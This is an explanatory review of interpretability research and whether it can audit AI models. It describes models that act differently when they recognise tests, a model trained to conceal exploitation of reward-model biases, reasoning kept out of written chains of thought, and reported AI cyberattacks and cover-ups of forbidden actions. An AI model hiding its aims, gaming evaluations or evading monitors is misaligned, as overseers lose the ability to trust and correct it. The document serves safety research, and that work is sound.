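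Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that a model was aware of being tested in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never mentioned this in writing. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a common programming benchmark, and less than 1% in real conversations. The low rate in real conversations matters because a response counts as aware if any one description of the model's internal activity shows awareness. If one description in a thousand were a false alarm, this rule would wrongly count about 5% of responses as aware.

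Nobody can check directly what a model "believes", so the researchers tested the measure by changing things that should affect that belief. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every test. It also rose when they pushed the model's activity towards the pattern found when a prompt announces a test, and fell when they pushed it away. These results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not taking its percentages literally. Across the whole blackmail test, measured awareness was lower than the awareness the model openly wrote down, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

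Awareness also doesn't show that a model would have behaved worse without it. Testing that would require weakening the awareness and checking whether harmful actions became more common. An easier way to detect awareness would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but prefer their internal measure because the model could reach its answer by rereading the whole conversation, or could answer dishonestly. They don't report a direct comparison, so it is unclear how much the internal measure adds.

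### Descriptions can be invented

The descriptions contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korean historical records included a chronicle that wasn't in the text. Statements about general themes were true more often than statements about specific details, and a statement that recurred over several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. Deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this difference was too noisy to use for checking single statements. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

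A reader can catch an invented quotation by looking at the original text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way. The second copy is also a full language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activity doesn't contain. This is a real concern because its early training used summaries in which another model guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at that point in a text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they test by other means. The method also produces 500 tokens of description for each token of text, which is too much for routine monitoring.

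### Auditing a model with a planted aim

Marks and colleagues built a model in 2025 that allows a fairer test, because its hidden aim is known. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional study of reward models, which grade answers in training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking chocolate in recipes and, more harmfully, disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. To succeed, an auditor has to discover that the model knows its odd habits exploit errors in its graders, not just list the habits.

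In earlier work, Bricken and colleagues gave this task to AI agents equipped with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The agents could succeed if the autoencoder had been trained on data that included the invented documents, but failed if it hadn't. They may have been using it partly to search the training data, which would help little if documents that reveal the answer were rare or didn't exist.

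Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own tools only on general text. According to Anthropic, agents that could read descriptions of the model's activity found the hidden aim 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

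This is a clear advantage on a task where conversation alone nearly always failed, though most audits with the new tool failed too. Repeating the audit would help. If the attempts were independent, ten audits with a 13% success rate would include at least one success 75% of the time, compared with at most 26% for a 3% success rate. But in a real audit, nobody would know which of the ten reports was right.

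The descriptions also call for caution because the copy that writes them started out as the audited model. It had therefore been trained on the invented documents too, and may partly have been recalling them. The descriptions also depended on which layer the tool read, and those from a later layer mentioned particular habits but not reward models. When agents could search the pretraining documents, they did well by searching alone and gained nothing from the descriptions. For a developer who has the training data, reading it may sometimes be the best way to find out why a model acts as it does.

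### When is it enough to ask the model?

A tool for looking inside a model can seem impressive simply because nobody questioned the model properly. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Pando* by controlling how honestly models explain themselves. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a two-billion-weight model to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden rule that depended on one to four of the fields.

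Some copies learned to explain their true rule, and some learned to give a false explanation that cited entirely different fields. The rest had no training in explanation. An AI agent then saw a copy's answers to ten examples, sometimes with one extra source of information, and predicted the copy's answers to 90 more. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly.

| Extra information | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
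|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanations were true, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient attribution and its refinement, relevance patching, improved predictions by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The other tools gave no reliable benefit, including the logit lens, a popular method that converts a middle layer's activity into the words it would predict.

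The successful tools estimate how much each field affects the answer, while the others show what the model represents. Gradient attribution, for example, calculates how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the representation of each field changed slightly. Suppose a copy's answers depend on price but not colour. Its activity will still represent the colour clearly, since the text mentions it, so a tool that shows what is represented may list colour prominently, but the gradient for colour will be close to zero. On the car task, whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores beyond what the field's name and value explained, compared with at most 2% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoders.

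Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let I be the information, in nats, that the tool's output provides about a new answer beyond the examples and the model's explanation. The improvement in accuracy is at most

√(I/2)

A gain of 5 percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats. If the examples and the explanation already provide all the information the tool could, the gain is zero, however accurate the tool is.

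The advantage of looking inside also shrank as the number of examples grew. With three examples, relevance patching scored about 10 points higher than the agent with no extra information when explanations were false or missing. With ten examples, a simple program without internal access took a vote among all the decision rules that fitted them. It scored 77.1% on the copies with no trained explanation and 78.5% on those with a false one, nearly matching the best internal tool. But the program relied on knowing the form of the rules, which an auditor of a real model would not know. These small models also gave false explanations they had been trained to give, which is a much simpler problem than a capable model that misleads selectively.

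### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading this "chain of thought" is one of the easiest ways to learn why a model acts. It works best when a task is too hard to solve without writing down intermediate steps. When the model doesn't need to write them down, the text may not show how it reached its answer, just as someone who can multiply two long numbers in their head may write only the result.

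Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more priority to monitoring models' activity directly.

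If a model can reason silently, auditors have less reason to assume that a harmful plan complicated enough to matter would have to appear in its text. This ability doesn't show that the model conceals anything, and most of what it leaves out may be harmless. But investigators already face this problem in real incidents. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, where explaining what happened often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

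### Could either method reliably detect deception?

In 2025 Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued against the view, which he had once held, that only interpretability can protect us from a deceptive AI. The reasoning for that view is that a system can output anything, but its internal activity would be harder to fake. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described his team's turn towards more practical aims.

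Nanda calls the argument an "isolated demand for rigor" because it holds testing to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and networks store many features in overlapping patterns that are hard to separate. Showing that a model isn't deceptive would require confidence that nothing had been missed, which finding evidence of deception does not. A future system might also learn to obscure its internal activity. Nanda would be shocked if probes, which often fail on new data, could detect deception with over 99% confidence in new generations of models. He expects neither approach to be highly reliable for a superintelligent system, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He excludes breakthroughs that AI researchers might produce because he finds them too hard to predict.

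Nanda's alternative is to combine imperfect methods that make different mistakes. If testing misses 20% of deceptive models, an internal monitor misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, the two together miss 6%. But if the monitor misses every deceptive model that testing misses, the two together still miss 20%. Internal methods are therefore most useful where they catch what tests miss, even if they are less accurate overall. Nanda also considers this combination more promising for the powerful but not yet superintelligent systems that will come first.

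One reader, who works on AI control (limiting the harm that untrustworthy models can do), largely agreed with Nanda but thought the argument relied too much on written reasoning, which future models may replace with internal codes that people can't read. Another reader suggested that someone who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. A third replied that existing explanations cover perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts they address. Nanda added that dangerous behaviour could still arise from many pieces that each seem harmless.

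A stronger objection is that experiments may overstate how well questioning works on commercial chatbots. Companies train these chatbots heavily to sound friendly and trustworthy, while researchers do much less of this with the models they build for audits. A commercial chatbot's internal activity could therefore reveal more than its words. Nanda agreed in principle, but he thinks some black-box methods would still work. For example, auditors could ask the same questions of many copies that can't coordinate and look for inconsistencies, or edit a model's written reasoning so that it concludes it is not being tested.

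Another reader pointed out that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test anyone runs, those answers can't distinguish them, whereas the obstacles to interpretability may be only practical. The twin networks support the point about tests. The point about interpretability holds only for researchers who can reach the relevant parts of a network, because some questions about the networks with unrecorded units stayed open however much data those networks produced. Developers can read and change every weight of their own models, so they don't face that barrier. But they can't run a model on every possible prompt, and most of what they conclude about its mechanisms still rests on a sample.

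## How much must be understood, and does it carry over to other models?

Developers who have access to every weight of a model still have to decide how much of it to explain. They can read a single signal, for example by training a probe to detect whether the model treats a situation as a test. They can trace the cause of one behaviour by finding the parts that seem to produce it and changing them to confirm that they do. Or they can try to reverse-engineer the whole network to explain everything it does.

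Researchers have come close to fully explaining only very small networks, such as those that add numbers on a clock face. Even for these, they disagree about whether the clock and pizza solutions are one algorithm or two.

### Which purposes need which depth?

One reliable signal can be enough to monitor a model or forecast its behaviour. In the models that turned statements into questions, some attention heads slightly improved the forecast even though disabling them changed almost nothing. But a signal used without understanding why it works can fail without warning when conditions change, as many probes do.

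Developers usually need to know what caused a fault before they can repair it. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English messages in Russian, a probe that detected the coming switch could have helped block those answers, but preventing them required finding the half-translated training examples responsible.

Tracing a cause can also correct a misleading test. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, and the model then scores lower on questions about it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of such models with those of the originals. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, by something like a backdoor. A low score can't distinguish a model that has lost the knowledge from one that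 has only blocked access to it. (A black-box test might reveal this too, if a little retraining brought the knowledge back.)

Ruling out a hidden mechanism is much harder, because researchers have to account for every part that could hold one. If they have explained 99% of a network with a million neurons, 10,000 neurons remain unexplained, and the XOR networks needed only two neurons to respond to a particular combination of inputs.

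A January 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues found it unsettled whether any task requires mechanistic work. Barez and colleagues also list when mechanistic understanding is necessary as one of the field's open problems. The question probably remains open in part because few studies compare an internal method with the best available alternative.

### Why two laboratories changed their aims

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI safe. It now chooses "proxy tasks" for its projects, which are measurable tasks where success would be real evidence of progress towards the eventual goal.

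The team's main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had also become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its activity that tracked this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. Showing that a model behaves better because it recognises a test requires this kind of experiment. The 8% is rough because the subtraction only partly removed the awareness and may have had side effects. The researchers got a useful result from one direction without explaining how the rest of the model works.

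The team also drew on its own disappointment with sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and mostly measured how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features active at once. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, but nobody knew how useful a smaller error would be. The team learned more from concrete tasks. For example, it had predicted that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was largely false. Nanda adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that simple steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activity or subtracting one, worked better than complex methods.

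The announcement argues that more researchers should take the pragmatic approach, but it does not call for an end to ambitious work and concedes that such work might succeed with more time and investment. One reader objected that planning research around its expected benefits steers people away from breakthroughs, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be used for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both could be right about different kinds of research, so the disagreement is partly about how much time is left and whether small improvements would be enough.

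Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team previously aimed mainly to understand networks fully, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how training will shape a model. It still does basic science by studying model cognition at several levels of abstraction.

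### The case for explaining everything

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which he presents as a personal opinion. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture may be misleading. A proper debugger lets programmers watch the program run, which often exposes wrong assumptions they hadn't noticed.

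Gao also expects future systems to differ greatly from current ones. Someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to predict which changes will break it. A programmer who fixes a program by trying different settings until it runs can't tell when it will fail again.

He also disputes that ambitious work lacks a measure of progress. One test of an explanation is to replace everything outside the proposed mechanism with its average activity and see whether the model still does the task. In 2022 researchers explained how a model completes the sentences about Anna and Tom. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total, and they left out the ordinary layers. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Its test is also slightly stricter, because it takes the averages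 from general text instead of from similar sentences.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gao's team trained new models with few connections rather than explaining existing ones. Neurons chosen at random from these models are also much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. He acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise. Gao sees this as leaving room to measure progress, but it also shows how distant the goal is.

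A reader raised a more basic objection, that AI systems inherit much of the detail of the world, which no person can hold in mind. Answering a single question about a model is hardly easier, because some structure elsewhere in the network could invalidate the answer. The reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but these are unreliable because some parts of a network compensate when researchers remove others, and some attention heads work against the network's answer. The reader asked how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao settles for approximate answers.

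Another reader suggested that training a model against an internal signal also rewards it for hiding whatever the signal measures. A deeper explanation might let developers remove the cause, and might be harder for the model to evade. Ambitious work would then stay useful for longer, provided it succeeds in time.

### Are neurons already readable?

Most researchers gave up reading individual neurons because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts that rarely interfere with each other. If so, researchers have to train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

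Cammarata, who helped to establish the standard view and now works at the company Goodfire, rejects this account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay he calls a working hypothesis. According to a summary of its press coverage, *Media Monitor* (2026), he now thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape found in both cars and cats. He blames InceptionV1's other unreadable neurons mostly on flaws in its architecture and on weak tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions also kept unrelated things separate, with one neuron for cars in general where larger versions had several for particular kinds.

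He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to neurons that start with one job and then develop related ones. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its jobs were unrelated.

For language models, Cammarata relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as one job and how much weight weak activity is given. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages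 and steam engines.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, offer a different kind of support by examining both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron makes "John" more likely, which connects two inputs that otherwise seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

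Even if we can read each neuron, we can't read the network if too many of them act at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at a time. They tested a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. When they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the loss rose by just 2.9%.

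inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The table shows the four families of models without experts. The growth in model size comes from the nominal sizes.

| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Growth in model size | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
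|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If each of the 286,000 neurons had a ten-word description, an account of how the largest Gemma model processes one token would take almost three million words, and it would still omit how the neurons affect one another. AI agents could read it, and Cammarata wants to use agents for large-scale experiments, but a person would then depend on the agents' summary. The study measures only how many neurons a model needs, so it doesn't test Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

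Other specialists were also cautious. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside leading models. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because researchers can know what most parts of a network respond to without knowing what those parts do together.

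### Is the goal itself mistaken?

The most sweeping criticism is *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott. They argue that years of work on one promising method after another have produced little insight into how AI systems behave. They blame the assumption that a complex system has an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns spread across a network's activity, much as meteorologists predict storms without following molecules and psychologists explain decisions without going neuron by neuron.

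That alternative still involves looking inside the model. The direction that tracked Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests is such a pattern, so Hendrycks and the DeepMind team now agree on more than their history suggests. The argument about length is a strong reason to doubt that one person could understand an entire model, but a weaker objection to tracing a single behaviour, since the explanation of one fault can be short even if the model is enormous.

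Despite his doubts about Cammarata's essay, Potts defends the field's record in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus found a better image classifier by using a method that shows what a network responds to. The discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for fixed-memory language models. These successes improved the models' abilities, but they don't show that looking inside made a model safer, which is the benefit most of this debate concerns.

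A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raised a middle possibility, that researchers might explain a model separately on many small regions of its possible inputs, even if no single explanation covers all of them. A developer could then trust each explanation within its region, but would still need to know whether the regions covered every input that mattered.

### What would convergence save?

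The total work needed to explain models in depth also depends on how often researchers have to produce a new explanation. Suppose analysing a model from scratch takes 100 days, and checking whether its parts match those of an already analysed model takes 5. If 90% of the parts match, each further model takes 5 days of checking and 10 days of new analysis. Ten models then take 235 days instead of 1,000. If only 3% match, each further model takes 102 days, so checking for matches takes more time than it saves.

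The best-known result for single neurons is closer to the second case. Gurnee and colleagues took five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed and compared the activity of every pair of neurons across models on 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts in the other models that were consistently active on the same inputs. These neurons usually had clear functions, such as responding to a particular letter or adjusting how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Models with different architectures or training data would probably have even fewer matches.

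This count probably understates what the models have in common. If one model has a single neuron for cars and another has three for different kinds of car, these neurons may not match closely enough to be counted. A rotation can also match two models' activity when their individual neurons differ, as in *Plato's Key*. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, agents could label each new model's neurons directly, which would reduce the work of analysis even if no neuron recurred across models.

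Features seem to recur across models more often than neurons do. In 2024 Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to compare a transformer with a Mamba model. They found that most of the features were similar, and that the Mamba model continued repeated patterns with a mechanism structurally similar to the transformer's induction heads. These similarities are encouraging because the two architectures handle earlier tokens so differently.

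Sparse autoencoders are themselves trained networks, and their results depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that when they trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of one Llama model, only about 30% of the features were shared. The model was identical each time, so the differences came from the autoencoders. A failure to match features between two models may therefore be weak evidence that the models differ, and a catalogue of features from one model may be incomplete even for that model.

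### Do layers play the same roles in different models?

A coarser similarity would still help researchers decide where to look. *J-space, open models* (Elie, 2026) measured how small changes at each layer of a model affect its output. For each of 4,096 common tokens, the method finds the direction at that layer that makes the token more likely. These directions form the layer's "dictionary", and CKA compares the shapes of two dictionaries.

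Two separate measurements of the same model scored about 0.997, while two different trained models, compared at the same relative depth, scored around 0.5 to 0.7. The directions for 4,096 tokens overlap heavily, and a typical middle layer uses the equivalent of only 200 to 600 independent directions. We can use this to estimate the score that chance would produce. For n entries that use r independent directions, two unrelated random dictionaries would have a CKA of about

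r / (n + r)

With n = 4,096, this gives 0.05 for 200 directions and 0.13 for 600. The models are therefore much more alike than expected by chance, though far from interchangeable. Some of the similarity may arise only because every model treats related words alike, which doesn't require similar mechanisms.

When Elie compared a model's layers with one another, they fell into three blocks: one near the input, a long one in the middle and a small one near the output. A researcher could use these blocks to decide which layers of a new model to examine first. The findings are preliminary, since an AI agent ran the experiments almost by itself and Elie admits to not being an expert in the field. The measurements also change with the text used to make them.

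Research on how many neurons a model needs per token shows why such findings need checking on other models. Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in one model. In all four families without experts, inneratom-ai found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed rose at very different rates. The result from Tigges and colleagues also depended on their method. They left untouched one expert that is active for every token, and counting it raises the share of neurons they kept from about 8% to 18%.

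### The same answer for different reasons

People outside the lab that built a model often can't look inside it. They may have to study an open model instead and hope that the explanation also holds for the closed one. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests whether such explanations carry over, using questions with two possible answers and eleven Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini models.

The method uses each model's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to one of the answers. The researchers delete one piece of the input at a time and record how much the log-odds change. Suppose two models each give an 88% probability that a film review is positive, which is a log-odds of 2. If we delete the word "superb", the log-odds might fall to −1 in one model but only to 1.8 in the other. Both models call the full review positive, but only the first relies heavily on that word.

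The eleven models agreed far more on answers than on reasons. An explanation of why an open model gave an answer may therefore be wrong for a closed model that gave the same answer. However, deleting words one at a time can miss some that a model relies on. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", removing either one may change little even though the model relies on both. Two models could also rely on different words but combine them by the same method, which deletion would not show.

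The internal measurements were misleading in another way. Attention patterns, for instance, were very similar across models but only weakly predicted which parts of the input affected the answer. Someone who compared them might conclude that the models reached their answers in the same way, but deleting words from the input would show that they did not. Deleting words requires only the closed model's output probabilities, so for questions like these it is better to test the closed model directly than to look inside a substitute.

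Outsiders still depend on open models for questions about mechanisms that deletion can't answer. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's methods work on the laboratories' unpublished architectures. The post considers it reasonable to expect at least some of the work to transfer, perhaps until laboratories adopt fully recurrent models.
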